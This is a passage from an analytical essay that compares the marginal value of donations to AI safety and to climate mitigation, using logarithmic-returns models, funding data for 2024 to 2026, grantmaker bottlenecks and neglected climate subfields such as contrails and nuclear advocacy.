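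Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that works on AI policy, led a letter from two dozen organisations and companies asking Congress to increase NIST's funding. That funding then rose from $1.16 billion to $1.85 billion, though there is no evidence that the letter caused the increase. NIST's budget slides appear to show that about $405 million of the 2026 money went to projects that members of Congress had picked for outside organisations. NIST's laboratory programmes did not share in the increase, and their funding fell slightly, from $857 million to $844 million.

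The same counterfactual question applies to private money. Evard cites data from blended finance, in which public or charitable lenders accept worse terms so that private investors will join a project. Each dollar on easier terms can bring in several private dollars. But development banks and government agencies supply most of the money on easier terms, so a foundation with a small share of the deal can't claim credit for all of the private investment. Some of the investors might also have joined anyway.

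A group that saves $50 million of useful public lending from a cut achieves as much as one that wins $50 million more, even though no new money appears in any total. *Midway Through a Tumultuous 2026, Where Do We Stand* (2026), from the American environmental group NRDC, describes political support for international public climate finance as waning. In 2025 Founders Pledge made a grant focused on the Loan Programs Office, which lends American public money to energy projects that banks often consider too new. AI safety donors have much less public money to defend.

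## Does an extra dollar do more where less has been given?

An extra dollar probably does more in the field that has received less, if the two fields are about equally promising. People usually estimate the difference by assuming that every doubling of a field's funding does the same amount of good. If a doubling were worth as much in AI safety as in climate, an extra dollar in 2024 would have done about 60 times as much good in AI safety as in climate, and an extra dollar in 2026 would do about 8 times as much.

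The shape of that curve is a guess, and so is the assumption that doubling giving does equal good in both fields. If doubling climate giving does more than 8 times as much good as doubling AI safety giving, an extra dollar in 2026 does more good in climate.

### From doublings to the next dollar

Suppose the good done in a field equals k times the natural logarithm of its funding, x. Each doubling of funding then adds the same amount of good, about 0.69k, so going from $100 million to $200 million does as much good as going from $10 billion to $20 billion. The value of the next dollar is k/x. If two fields have the same k and one has ten times as much money, the next dollar does a tenth as much good in the better-funded field.

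Dividing the slope for AI safety by the slope for climate gives:

value of a dollar to AI safety ÷ value of a dollar to climate = (climate funding ÷ AI safety funding) × (k for AI safety ÷ k for climate)

The model draws heavily on a series of posts that Owen Cotton-Barratt wrote for the Global Priorities Project. In the guide to the series, *Estimating the cost-effectiveness of research*, Cotton-Barratt (2014) calls logarithmic returns a reasonable first approximation for a field of research and thinks the methods may also suit one-off projects such as political lobbying.

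The reasoning assumes that a field has many separate problems, some far harder than others. For example, ten might cost about $1 million each to solve, ten $10 million and ten $100 million, with each solution doing about the same good on average. The easiest ten would cost $10 million in all, the next ten $100 million and the hardest ten $1 billion. Each tenfold rise in spending therefore buys about ten more solutions, so the good done grows roughly with the logarithm of spending.

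Cotton-Barratt assumes that difficulty is spread fairly evenly over a very wide range, that harder problems aren't much more valuable than easy ones, and that no single solution is worth far more than the rest. The last assumption is doubtful for both causes, since one law or one technical discovery might matter more than a hundred ordinary grants. Cotton-Barratt suggests treating such a case as a single problem of unknown difficulty. The benefit, averaged over how hard the problem might be, still grows roughly with the logarithm of spending.

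Returns can still diminish roughly logarithmically when donors don't know in advance which problems are easy. Cotton-Barratt modelled 100 equally valuable problems, each 5% harder than the one before, with funders who know nothing about them and so work on all of them at once. Raising total spending from 1,000 units to 2,000 cut the value of the next unit by a factor of about 1.4, compared with 2 on a logarithmic curve. With 200 problems, the factor was 1.9. The logarithmic approximation is least accurate near the beginning and end of a field, and AI safety may still be near its beginning.

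### What k stands for

The constant k combines how much is at stake with how much of it money can change. If both fields received the same sum each year, the ratio of their k values would show how much the next dollar is worth in one field relative to the other.

80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* calculates the value of an extra dollar from scale, which is the good done by solving the whole problem, and solvability, which is the share of the remaining problem that a doubling of effort would solve. Multiplying the two gives the value of a doubling, and dividing that by current resources gives the value of the next dollar, so this is the same model in other words. 80,000 Hours thinks returns most likely diminish logarithmically.

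Cotton-Barratt arrives at three similar factors from a different starting point and gives a formula for tractability, p ÷ ln(y/z), where z is the money spent so far, y is some larger total, and p is the chance of solving the problem by the time spending reaches y. For example, nuclear fusion might have $5 billion of spending a year, $1 trillion of benefit a year from success, and a 50% chance of success by the time total spending reaches 100 times its present level. The natural logarithm of 100 is 4.6, so an extra dollar is worth 0.5 × $1 trillion ÷ ($5 billion × 4.6), or about $22. If annual spending were twice as high and the other figures stayed the same, an extra dollar would be worth about $11.

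The logarithm in that formula keeps tractability from varying very much. Suppose a donor thinks climate change has a 50% chance of being solved with ten times the money spent so far, and AI safety has only a 20% chance with a thousand times the money. The formula then makes climate only 7.5 times as tractable. With equal stakes, that difference would have fallen far short of cancelling the sixtyfold gap in 2024, but it almost cancels the eightfold gap in 2026.

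*Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* argues more generally that solvability varies by roughly a hundredfold to a thousandfold among problems worth analysing, less than the ten-thousandfold the 80,000 Hours scoring system allows. Even this narrower range is wide enough to reverse the comparison between climate and AI safety in any of the three years. Scale could vary much more, and it depends on how a donor compares deaths from warming with a chance of human extinction.

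80,000 Hours usually counts only direct effort as funding and accounts for indirect effort by lowering solvability. A donor who uses philanthropic giving as x leaves out roughly $2 trillion a year of clean-energy investment, and should give climate a lower k than if that investment didn't exist, because investors will already have funded some of the best projects. The same correction applies to AI safety, since AI companies have their own safety teams. It is probably smaller there because donors pay for a much larger share of the work.

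### How much the case weakened between 2024 and 2026

Climate received about 60 times as much as AI safety in 2024, 25 times as much in 2025 and 8 times as much in 2026, if climate giving has held steady and AI safety funders carry out their plans. The table shows how many times as much good a dollar does in AI safety as in climate, for different beliefs about k.

| k for AI safety ÷ k for climate | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
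|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 600 | 250 | 80 |
| 1 | 60 | 25 | 8 |
| 1/10 | 6 | 2.5 | 0.8 |
| 1/50 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.16 |

A donor who thought a doubling of climate giving was worth ten times as much as a doubling of AI safety giving should have valued an extra dollar to AI safety in 2024 six times as much as an extra dollar to climate. With the same beliefs, that donor should now slightly prefer climate. A donor who thinks the two doublings are equally valuable should still prefer AI safety.

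To break even with AI safety, climate needed a k 60 times as high in 2024 and needs one 8 times as high now. That multiple falls to around 4 or 5 if we count only foundations' climate giving and spread AI safety grants over the years in which funders pay them.

80,000 Hours is reasonably confident in a ranking when two problems differ by at least 4 points on its scale, which is a hundredfold difference in the value of extra work. It treats a difference of 3 points or less, about thirtyfold, as more of a close call. In 2024 the funding gap alone was sixtyfold, so AI safety needed a k only 1.7 times as high as climate's to reach a hundredfold difference. In 2026 it would need one about 12 times as high.

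Under the model, donors dividing a fixed sum do the most good when each field's share of the money matches its share of the total k. Climate now gets about 89% of the roughly $17 billion given to the two causes, which would be the best split if its k were 8 times AI safety's. If the two values were equal, the best split would be about $8.4 billion each.

### This year's money or all the money so far?

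The ratios above use a single year's giving as x. But if donors fund the easiest work first, the value of an extra dollar depends on all the money spent so far, because that affects how much of the easy work is left.

ClimateWorks' estimates of climate giving from 2019 to 2024 add up to about $63 billion, using the midpoint of each range. If giving in 2025 and 2026 matched the 2024 level, the total would be $93 billion, not counting anything before 2019. Manifund's Trace database had tracked $3.5 billion of AI safety funding by November 2026, and that total may reach $4.8 billion once funders make the rest of the grants they expect this year. Climate has therefore received about 20 to 27 times as much as AI safety in total, compared with 8 times as much per year.

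Cotton-Barratt gives a reason for using the yearly figure anyway when other people are funding the problem too. They may well solve it eventually, so a gift mostly brings the solution forward. A single funder who pays for everything should look at the accumulated total instead. If a field spends $1.85 billion a year, an extra $1 million buys just under five hours of its work. At the 2024 level of $260 million a year, the same gift would have bought about a day and a half. In climate philanthropy, at $15 billion a year, it buys 35 minutes.

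This version depends on the field's budget in the year when someone solves the problem. If AI safety giving reaches $10 billion a year by then, a $1 million gift made today brings the solution forward by less than an hour. Cotton-Barratt's simple formula can use today's budget because it assumes slow, steady growth, but AI safety giving has grown about sevenfold in two years, so the yearly ratio may still overstate the advantage of giving to AI safety.

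Cotton-Barratt also assumes that a gift doesn't change what other donors do. A gift might attract them by showing that the work is worthwhile, or put them off by leading them to think that someone has already filled the gap. Cotton-Barratt expected other funders not to react in the very short term, and perhaps to give less in the long term.

### Flatter and steeper curves

In a more general model, the next dollar is worth k/x^η, where η is what economists call an elasticity. If η is 1, returns are logarithmic. A dollar's value falls more slowly as a field grows if η is below 1, and faster if η is above 1. The comparison between the causes then uses the funding ratio raised to the power η, so the result depends heavily on η. The table assumes that k is the same for both causes.

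| η | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.375 | 4.6 | 3.3 | 2.2 |
| 0.5 | 7.7 | 5 | 2.8 |
| 1 | 60 | 25 | 8 |
| 1.5 | 465 | 125 | 23 |

If η is 0.5, AI safety's advantage from having less funding was modest even in 2024, and a k three times as high as AI safety's would be more than enough for climate to outweigh what remains of it. If η is 1.5, the funding gap is still a strong argument for giving to AI safety today.

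The forum post *Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility* explains where η comes from. Suppose a funder lowers its standard to accept grants that do half as much good per dollar. If it can then spend twice as much in total, η is 1. If there are so many fairly good grants that it can spend four times as much, η is 0.5. If it can spend only 1.6 times as much, η is 1.5.

Coefficient Giving has used both kinds of curve. According to the post, in 2021, when it was still Open Philanthropy, it modelled GiveWell's returns with an η of 0.375. More recently it said it treats the returns to grantmaking as logarithmic by default. Both can be reasonable, because returns may fall more slowly for GiveWell's malaria charities, which can repeat the same work in one district after another, than for research groups, which can't solve the same problem twice.

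In a comment on the post, Cotton-Barratt still favoured the logarithmic version for how hard it is to find important breakthroughs. But funders choose among proposals rather than breakthroughs, and Cotton-Barratt accepted that there could be lots of chances to fund mediocre research, "especially if you advertise that you're willing to pay for it". That would suggest a lower η for the proposals donors choose among.

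Climate probably has a lower η than AI safety because it covers so many kinds of work. When campaigns for solar power have enough money, a donor can move to cement, methane or forests, so the value of an extra dollar falls more slowly as giving grows. No one seems to have measured η for either cause.

### Very small fields, deadlines and interactions

The first dollar in an empty field can't always do the most good, although all of these curves imply that it does. A training programme, for example, may need several hundred thousand dollars before it can train anyone. 80,000 Hours accepts that returns might rise at very small scales, but it isn't sure, because early work also teaches people which problems are worth more effort. It thinks rising returns are more likely within an organisation than across a whole problem.

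AI safety as a whole is probably past that stage, with more than $1 billion expected in 2026, but parts of it may not be. If a topic has two part-time researchers, another $50,000 may do nothing, while a grant of $3 million could create a proper team. The funding ratio doesn't help in such cases, and a small donor would need to check whether anyone else will provide the rest.

Coefficient Giving thinks transformative AI may arrive within the next few years, which strengthens the case for giving to AI safety soon. It is preparing for a possible wave of new donors, and argues that money received today is worth more than money received in two years because organisations need time to hire and plan. If there were a 20% chance each year that AI became so powerful that further safety grants were useless, a gift delayed by three years would keep only about half of its expected value.

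But that is mostly an argument about when to give. Someone who plans to support both causes over a decade could give to AI safety now and to climate later, without changing the total for either. Climate money also does less good the later it is given, since a coal plant approved this year may run for decades, but there is no single date after which giving becomes useless.

The model leaves out some ways the two fields affect each other. If AI caused human extinction, earlier climate work would lose most of its long-run benefit. A 5% risk of extinction lowers the expected later benefits of climate work by 5%, which is very small compared with the other uncertainties, but a 50% risk halves them. Powerful AI might also make clean energy much cheaper, which would reduce the value of climate grants that take a long time to produce results, while new data centres could raise emissions and make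 some climate work more urgent. It's hard to say which effect is larger.

### What the evidence on returns shows

Drug research is a long-running example of falling returns. According to Scannell, the number of new drugs that the American regulator approved per inflation-adjusted dollar of research fell roughly a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010, or about 8% a year. If companies had won the same number of approvals every year while their spending grew by 8% a year, drugs per dollar would have fallen by about this much, and the cumulative number of drugs would have risen with the logarithm of cumulative spending.

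The drug data support a logarithmic curve only loosely. Stricter rules could explain some of the fall, and a count of drugs does not measure lives saved. The trend turned up slightly after 2010, but the number of eligible patients per new drug fell. A funder who counted safety papers or climate campaigns could be misled in the same way.

*The law of logarithmic returns* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) also draws on the history of research, on quality of life and on experience curves, which track how the cost of making something falls as total production grows. Solar panels are the best-known climate example. But these records cover whole industries or societies, so they are weak evidence of what the next grant to a climate charity would achieve.

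For AI safety, the most direct evidence comes from Coefficient. Its technical safety team gave about three and a half times as much in 2025 as in 2024, while tripling its staff, and judged that impact per dollar had stayed about the same. If the good done by the team's grants grew with the logarithm of its own spending, its last grant in 2025 would have done 29% as much good per dollar as its last grant in 2024. If it grew with the logarithm of the whole field's spending, the figure would be about 46%.

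So either the logarithmic model is wrong here, or other conditions improved at the same time and raised k along with x. Several probably did. The team had more people to look for grants, and the field had more researchers to apply for them. AI systems also became more capable, which gave safety researchers more to study and may have raised the value of each good project.

The judgement deserves some weight because the team knew private details about the groups it funded and would probably have noticed if it had started paying for obviously weaker work. But most of the 2025 grants were too recent for anyone to know their results, and a team that wants to grow has a reason to see no decline. "About the same" could also easily include a fall of a quarter or a third.

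Outsiders can't check much of the evidence either. Julian Hazell, who had just left Coefficient's AI governance team, writes in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (2026) that many of the most impressive successes are too sensitive to discuss in public. Coefficient could produce better evidence by asking outside reviewers to score a mixed sample of grants from 2024 and 2025 with the dates removed. The scores might show whether impact per dollar held steady between those years, but not how it compares with the impact of climate grants.

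### Are grantmakers the limit, and not money?

Some grantmakers think AI safety already has more money than its funders have time to give away well. Luke Muehlhauser, who works on Coefficient's AI grants, writes in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026, posted as lukeprog) that dozens of philanthropists hope to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance within several years, but only a tiny number of advisers can find and check projects for them. He says a new grantmaker at Coefficient would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and that when Coefficient hires one person fewer, that money usually stays in an account for another year.

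Hazell estimated in March 2026 that 30 to 60 people in the world investigate AI safety grants full time, and called this a low-confidence guess that took 20 minutes. If the estimate is right, the $1.85 billion that funders expect to give in 2026 is $31 million to $62 million per investigator. Hazell regularly saw proposals that seemed good enough to fund get rejected or wait too long, mostly because nobody had time to look at them properly.

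Both posts encourage people to become grantmakers, and Muehlhauser's is openly a job advertisement. It drew some sharp replies, including one from the blogger Scott Alexander, who has been a temporary grantmaker for the Survival and Flourishing Fund. He named five organisations that could each use another $10 million. The fund's evaluators direct millions of dollars to groups like these in a month or two of work. Alexander couldn't see how that could work while Coefficient was begging for staff and the groups still had funding gaps.

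Muehlhauser gave several reasons. Some groups want money from a wider range of funders, some have only recently become able to spend more, and others are waiting for Coefficient to review them. A group might also be able to use more money productively but not meet Coefficient's standard for impact per dollar. This is a case of diminishing returns, because Coefficient thinks the next dollar does less there than in its better grants.

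Another commenter, Marcus Abramovitch, doubted that there was a shortage of grantmakers. He counted roughly 1,400 people working on AI safety and 50 grantmakers, and one grantmaker for every 28 workers seemed like plenty to him. A Coefficient grantmaker replied that 1,400 was probably too low, and that the number of people already in the field is a poor guide because much of the job is bringing in new ones. That is a fair answer on the ratio, but Abramovitch also argued that if there is a lot of money and little to spend it on, some grantmakers might do more good by running projects themselves, which is harder to dismiss.

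Coefficient partly agrees that it lacks projects. It closed one open call for proposals so that staff could spend more time designing new organisations and recruiting founders. Muehlhauser counts the shortage of founders as a separate limit, but says grantmakers can ease it by searching longer. He says much of Coefficient's success so far has come from finding people outside its own networks.

Coefficient Giving can also get more done with its current staff. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the investigator. Coefficient approved a $10 million grant to the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after the first conversation. It still named staff time as its main limit in September 2026. Quicker checks may let through more weak grants, and it will take a few years to find out whether they do.

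Coefficient's steady impact per dollar is less surprising if good grants require grantmakers as well as money. Doubling the money alone would lead to hurried decisions and worse grants. Doubling both lets similar grantmakers each review the same number of proposals, so the average grant can stay as good. The 2025 result, when staff and grants both roughly tripled, fits this explanation better than it fits the idea that returns to money never fall.

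A donor who gives Coefficient another $100,000 may therefore achieve little until Coefficient hires someone to spend it. The money does more if the donor already knows a good group with a funding gap, because the donor then supplies the scarce judgement as well as the money. Many climate foundations also lack the staff to vet groups in countries they don't know. Nobody seems to have counted climate grantmakers, so it isn't clear which field has the greater shortage.

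## Which parts of climate work get little money, and does that change the comparison?

Foundations gave $840 million to clean electricity in 2024, while work on the warming from aircraft vapour trails gets less than $15 million a year. Most parts of climate work receive less than AI safety does as a whole, so donors can find work that gets little money without leaving climate. But parts of AI safety also get little money. A donor choosing between the causes should compare the best gift in each, since a field's total funding is a poor guide to the value of its best gift.

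### How uneven is climate giving?

Clean electricity is the best-funded climate sector by far, according to Menon and Dooley. Industry gets much less. Foundations spent about $130 million in 2023 on cutting emissions from making steel, cement, plastics and other goods, up from $45 million in 2019. Esmaeili and colleagues found that total climate giving grew about as fast, so industry's share stayed at 2% to 3%. Industry produces more than a third of the world's greenhouse gas emissions, and would have received about $1.6 billion if foundations had divided their climate money in proportion to emissions.

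Super pollutants are gases and particles, such as methane and soot, that warm the planet strongly but mostly for a short time. They cause around half of the rise in global temperature. Foundations gave $420 million or $440 million to reducing them from 2019 to 2023 (Esmaeili and colleagues give both figures). This was the fastest-growing sector, and in late 2023 philanthropies promised another $450 million, slightly more than the five-year total. Super pollutants are probably less neglected now than they were on average in those years.

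The table compares some parts of climate work with AI safety. The figures for the first three climate rows cover foundations only.

| Field | Giving per year, $ million | Period |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety as a whole | 570 | 2025 |
| Clean electricity | 840 | 2024 |
| Industry | 130 | 2023 |
| Super pollutants | about 85 | average, 2019–2023 |
| Nuclear power advocacy | 10–20 | recent estimate |
| Aircraft vapour trails | under 15 | revised estimate |
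| Hydrogen aircraft | under 2 | 2025 estimate |

The aviation figures come from Giving Green's *Reducing Aviation Emissions* and a later revision. Giving Green is a nonprofit that researches climate charities for donors. The nuclear figure comes from Founders Pledge.

If AI safety funders carry out their plans for 2026, they will give more than twice as much as foundations gave to clean electricity in 2024. AI safety would then receive more than any single climate sector in ClimateWorks' count, although that count leaves out giving by individuals.

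Some of the smallest amounts are for work in poorer countries. From 2019 to 2023, foundations spent an average of $20 million a year on climate work on industry in the United States, compared with about $3 million in India, $2 million in all of Africa and $10,000 in Latin America outside Brazil. Another $22 million a year went to industry work across several regions, and some of that presumably reached these places. Groups in poorer countries could also spend only about 14% of their funding as they chose, compared with nearly a third for groups in the United States and Europe.

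### Small compared with what?

Dividing a field into small parts can make each part look neglected. If an analyst splits climate work into a thousand equal parts, each has a thousandth of the money and a thousandth of the problem. If returns are logarithmic, the next dollar does exactly as much good as it did before the split. A subfield's small total matters only if its share of the money is smaller than its share of what donors could achieve.

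A crude test is to divide a subfield's share of the problem by its share of foundation giving. If doubling a subfield's funding does good in proportion to the warming or emissions it covers, this ratio is how many times as much good the next dollar does there as a dollar split across climate work in the same proportions as today's giving.

| Subfield | Share of the problem | Share of foundation giving | Result |
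|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | over a third of emissions | 2.7% | 12 |
| Super pollutants | about half of warming | 2.6% | 19 |
| Contrails, first estimate | 1–2% of warming | 0.08% | 12–24 |
| Contrails, revised estimate | 1–2% of warming | 0.25% | 4–8 |

The categories overlap, and the table mixes current emissions with past warming. It also relies on money being equally effective everywhere, which is often false.

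### Contrails and the missing $10 million

Contrails are white trails that form when water freezes around soot from jet engines. In cold, humid air they can spread into thin clouds that trap heat. Planes can avoid many of them by flying a little higher or lower. In 2023, researchers simulated about 85,000 American Airlines flight plans and found that rerouting could cut contrail warming by 73% with 0.11% more fuel. In a live trial, pilots cut the length of contrails by 54%, using 2% more fuel on the flights that changed course. *The Cost of Contrail Management*, by a group that works on avoiding contrails, estimates that doing this worldwide would cost about $1.75 per tonne of CO2e (range $0.50 to $14). Airlines would bear most of that cost, while donors pay for research and work on regulation.

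Giving Green first estimated that this research and advocacy received under $5 million a year, based on data from nine of the largest aviation funders. After learning of another source giving around $10 million a year, it raised the estimate to under $15 million. If returns are logarithmic, the higher figure cuts the estimated value of the next dollar by about two thirds. Giving Green also corrected the cost of avoiding contrails from under $1 a tonne, the low end of the range, to $1.75.

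Contrails still look promising, but the revision shows a general weakness in claims about neglect. Missing a funder always makes a field look smaller, so a ranking of many fields by neglect will tend to favor those whose funders are hardest to find. Adding a missed $10 million would change the total for clean electricity by about 1%, but it tripled the total for contrails. Estimates for AI safety have had the same problem, and a fuller count more than doubled one estimate of its 2024 giving.

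Philanthropy is also only part of the funding. The contrail group knows of at least $40 million from European and American public research programmes over the last few years, or roughly $10 million a year. Skift, a travel news company, reports that a British consortium has started a £5 million (about $6.7 million) project to test avoidance over part of the Atlantic for two winters. Google is contributing £1.4 million of staff time and computing to it, according to the Aerospace Technology Institute's *Operation Blue Skies Takes Off*. Airlines in the European Union already have to monitor and report warming effects other than CO2, and Blue Lines' *The contrail avoidance playbook for airlines is out* says pricing may follow in 2027.

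The group estimates that the research needed before contrail avoidance becomes routine will cost about $250 million in all, of which funders have already spent around $100 million. At $25 million a year from public and private sources, the remaining $150 million would take about six years to fund. The field may therefore need only a few more large gifts.

The size of the problem is also uncertain. *Exploring the Contribution of Short-Lived Climate Pollutants (SLCPs) Mitigation* (2025), from the UN's aviation agency, ICAO, finds that counting effects other than CO2 raises aviation's climate impact by 12% to 280%. The most cited study puts contrail warming at between 0.3 and 1.7 times its central estimate. Applying that range widens the revised row of the table from 4–8 to roughly 1–14.

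### Why some fields stay small

Contrails may have received little money because scientists established their importance only recently and donors have not caught up. That is the best reason for a field to be small, and other small fields are small for worse reasons.

Hydrogen aircraft get the least money of any approach in Giving Green's aviation report, at under $2 million a year. Giving Green rates their potential as high and their feasibility as low. Airbus has delayed its hydrogen airliner, planned for 2035, by five to ten years, and Universal Hydrogen, a leading start-up, has closed. Donors may be right to hesitate, although Giving Green still lists the work as a secondary option. Giving Green left public awareness campaigns about flying out of its strategy, even though they also get little money, at under $5 million a year.

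Donors seem to have avoided nuclear power partly out of dislike. Inside Philanthropy's *Philanthropy's Critical Nuclear Moment* (2019) describes a study by Matthew Nisbet of $556 million in climate grants from 2011 to 2015. Nisbet found no grants for promoting nuclear energy and $175,000 for opposing it. In a forum exchange that included Giving Green, Founders Pledge argued that environmental philanthropy has roots in the anti-nuclear movement and that supporting nuclear power still somewhat hurts donors' reputations. If so, nuclear work gets little money for social reasons, and good grants may have gone unfunded.

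The critic they were answering thought nuclear philanthropy was small for good reasons, since reactors are too expensive, advocacy does little to lower their cost, and companies and governments already promote the technology. Giving Green replied that nonprofits do different work. Some groups it supports have opposed policies the industry wants, such as insurance against cost overruns, and a reactor company has no reason to fund that opposition. Founders Pledge pointed to a US law that streamlined reactor licensing and to the pledge by more than 20 countries to triple nuclear capacity, but acknowledged that advocacy was only one of the causes.

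The critic's point about cost applies mostly to grants for persuading the public, which can't make a reactor cheaper. It's weaker against grants for better regulation or standard designs. The funding gap is also closing. Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Major Philanthropic Gift Establishes Nuclear Scaling Initiative* announced a $5 million gift and a $5 million matching challenge for a campaign to build reactors faster. The Bezos Earth Fund then added $3.5 million, according to its *Nuclear Scaling Initiative secures $3.5M to advance U.S. reactor orderbook*. If other donors give the $5 million needed to meet the match in full, the campaign will have raised $18.5 million, near the top of the estimate for the whole field's annual funding.

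Geothermal power gets very little philanthropic money but a lot of business investment. New drilling methods could make it possible to produce electricity from hot rock in many more places. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Next Gen Geothermal Webinar Feb 2025 Update* (2025) puts the investment needed by 2030 at $20 billion to $25 billion. Fervo Energy, which supplies Google, raised $255 million in a single round in 2024, C3 Newsmag reports. By contrast, Giving Green's *Project InnerSpace* describes funding gaps of $3.5 million and $2 million at a geothermal nonprofit, the smaller for policy reports and meetings with officials and companies. A gift would add almost nothing to what investors provide for drilling, but it could matter for the reports, which no single investor has much reason to fund. Giving Green makes a similar case for policy work in *Advancing Next-Generation Geothermal Energy*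 but has low confidence in its estimate of the effect.

Sunlight reflection gets little money, partly because many people think it's dangerous. It would cool the planet by sending some sunlight back to space, for example with particles high in the atmosphere. It doesn't cut emissions, so it falls outside climate mitigation as defined here. SRM360's *Who Funds Work on Solar Geoengineering?* (2026) counts $267 million in funding from all sources through 2025, including $102 million from philanthropy. Donors have committed another $101 million from 2026 onwards, and one company, Stardust Solutions, has raised $75 million from investors. Coefficient Giving is among the top three philanthropic funders.

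*Who Funds and Who Pays* (2026), from the Heinrich Böll Foundation, a German foundation critical of solar geoengineering, reports $128 million of spending on the technology between 2020 and 2025. Fewer than half of the payments it found had a known value, so the foundation thinks the true total is at least three to four times higher, or $384 million to $512 million. SRM360's figure for 2021 to 2025 is $214 million, so the two estimates of the total differ by about a factor of two, even though several groups watch the field closely.

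A geoengineering experiment in Alameda, California, ended after a public backlash, but its backers plan to fund more research, according to The Daily Climate's *Wealthy backers undeterred by failed geoengineering test*. Critics fear that the research will weaken efforts to cut pollution. Anyone who agrees should think an extra dollar does harm, however small the field is, while others may think the controversy keeps good research from being funded.

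It's hard to tell how much philanthropic money goes to alternative proteins, which replace meat and dairy, because ClimateWorks doesn't report them separately. It includes work on changing diets in food and agriculture, a category that received at least $1 billion from foundations between 2019 and 2023. The Good Food Institute counts more than $2 billion from governments, which suggests that philanthropy isn't the main source of money.

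### AI safety has neglected parts too

Policy and advocacy groups received perhaps $100 million to $200 million of AI safety giving in 2025, which is in the same range as foundation giving for cutting industrial emissions. Some of this AI safety money pays for research. Much less is available for direct lobbying and election campaigns, because American private foundations can't fund campaigns and face strict limits on lobbying.

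Manifund's bulletin sorts money by funder rather than by subject, so it gives no total for safety work in Asia or for digital minds, the study of whether AI systems could have experiences that matter morally. It includes some international grants, such as the Packard Foundation's for meetings of leading scientists, but these don't show how much a whole continent receives.

Work on digital minds is harder to fund because Good Ventures stopped supporting it. Researchers in this area must compete for money from other AI safety funders, which totaled about $157 million in 2025 across all kinds of work. New funders may have eased the shortage since then.

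These gaps need the same scrutiny as the climate ones. Work on digital minds gets little money partly because people disagree about whether the problem is real. Work in Asia may get little money because foreign funders know few organisations there, or because governments restrict what those organisations can do. An AI company may already have a team working on a topic that donors think is neglected, such as a particular safety technique.

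### Comparing the best with the best

A rough calculation shows how the choice of subfield can matter. If doubling all climate giving does as much good as doubling all AI safety giving, the foundations-only figures for 2026 imply that an ordinary dollar does about 3 times as much good in AI safety as in climate. Benjamin Todd estimated in late 2024 that AI safety groups Good Ventures wouldn't fund had to be 1.5 to 3 times as good to win a grant elsewhere. If that is still true, a dollar to one of those groups does roughly 5 to 10 times as much good as an ordinary climate dollar.

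The first estimate for contrails was 12 to 24 times, which would have put contrails clearly ahead. It missed one funder, and including that funder lowers the estimate to 4 to 8 times, which is close to a tie.

Industry, at 12, and super pollutants, at 19, come out ahead of neglected AI safety work, but only if a dollar makes as much progress in those areas as in climate work generally. If progress on steel and cement is half as easy, industry falls to 6 and is no longer ahead. The case for super pollutants is stronger because cutting methane leaks is one of the cheapest ways to slow warming, though the new commitments will already have funded some of the best opportunities.

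The result also depends on the assumption that doubling AI safety giving does as much good as doubling climate giving. If it does ten times as much, a dollar for neglected AI safety work does 50 to 100 times as much good as an ordinary climate dollar, and far more than a dollar for any of these climate subfields. If it does a tenth as much, even an ordinary climate dollar does at least as much good as a dollar for neglected AI safety work. The choice of climate subfield can change the decision only for donors whose views lie between these extremes.

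Funding differences between subfields also matter more to small donors. Someone with $10,000 can put it all into the best funding gap they find and barely shrink the gap. Someone who put $100 million into contrail work would be giving nearly seven times its yearly philanthropic income, and the first $15 million would halve the value of the next dollar. Very large donors have to spread their money across many subfields, so the totals for whole fields are a better guide for them.

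## What do charity evaluators say the best climate groups achieve per dollar?

The best-known estimate is from 2018, when Founders Pledge calculated that a gift to the Clean Air Task Force (CATF), an American advocacy group, would prevent a tonne of CO2e for about $0.29, with a range of $0.03 to $5.50. The estimate depends mostly on how much credit CATF deserves for laws that many other groups also worked on.

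Founders Pledge and Giving Green, the two main evaluators of climate charities, now put much less weight on figures like this. They still think their recommended groups do far more per dollar than an ordinary carbon offset. They're probably right, but nobody has measured how much more.

### How the evaluators choose

Giving Green began in 2019 by rating carbon offsets, which let buyers pay for emissions cuts elsewhere. It found that many projects cut emissions by less than claimed. Some did well, including BURN's efficient cookstoves, which were backed by randomised trials, but Giving Green doubted that handing out stoves could cut emissions on the scale needed. It now looks for "systems change", meaning work that changes laws, technologies or markets.

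Giving Green first picks strategies, such as cutting emissions from shipping, and then looks for groups that carry them out. It judges each strategy by its scale, feasibility and need for more money, criteria close to Coefficient Giving's importance, tractability and neglectedness. According to Giving Green's *High-Impact Climate Donations in 2026* (2026), it reassesses most strategies every two years. It uses estimates of cost per tonne to check whether a claim is plausible, and doesn't rank groups by them.

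Founders Pledge reached a similar view using a different method. It compared several kinds of work, including finance for rainforest protection and a campaign for a carbon tax with the revenue returned to households, and concluded that the best option was advocacy for policies that speed up neglected technologies. It has since paid more attention to political risk, and now spreads grants across regions and political camps so that one election can't undo everything it has funded.

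The table combines the groups in Founders Pledge's *Support High-Impact Climate Solutions* and Giving Green's *List of Top Climate Nonprofits* for 2025–2026.

| Group | Recommended by | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Clean Air Task Force | Both | Worked early on advanced nuclear power, deep geothermal energy and methane |
| Future Cleantech Architects | Both | Technical research that has influenced EU policy on heavy industry |
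| DEPLOY/US | Founders Pledge | Builds support for clean energy on the American right |
| Innovation Initiative | Founders Pledge | Coordinates groups that defend US energy research budgets |
| Energy for Growth Hub | Founders Pledge | Has helped change energy policy in emerging economies |
| Good Food Institute | Giving Green | Wins public research money for alternatives to meat |
| Opportunity Green | Giving Green | Uses law and advocacy to cut aviation and shipping emissions |
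| Project InnerSpace | Giving Green | Makes new geothermal projects less risky to finance |

The two evaluators agree more than the table suggests. Giving Green (2025) also announced grants from its own fund to the Innovation Initiative and Energy for Growth Hub, so it supports four of Founders Pledge's five groups. Giving Green's five top picks were due to receive $14.4 million of the $26 million in that round. In 2026 it still called the list a strong option for most donors.

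All five of Giving Green's top groups are American or European, although its *Research-Backed Climate Giving* points out that low- and middle-income countries produce two thirds of emissions and get about nine times less climate philanthropy per tonne. Giving Green has hired a researcher in India and plans reports on the Indian and Indonesian power sectors, so its next list may be different.

### The Clean Air Task Force estimate, step by step

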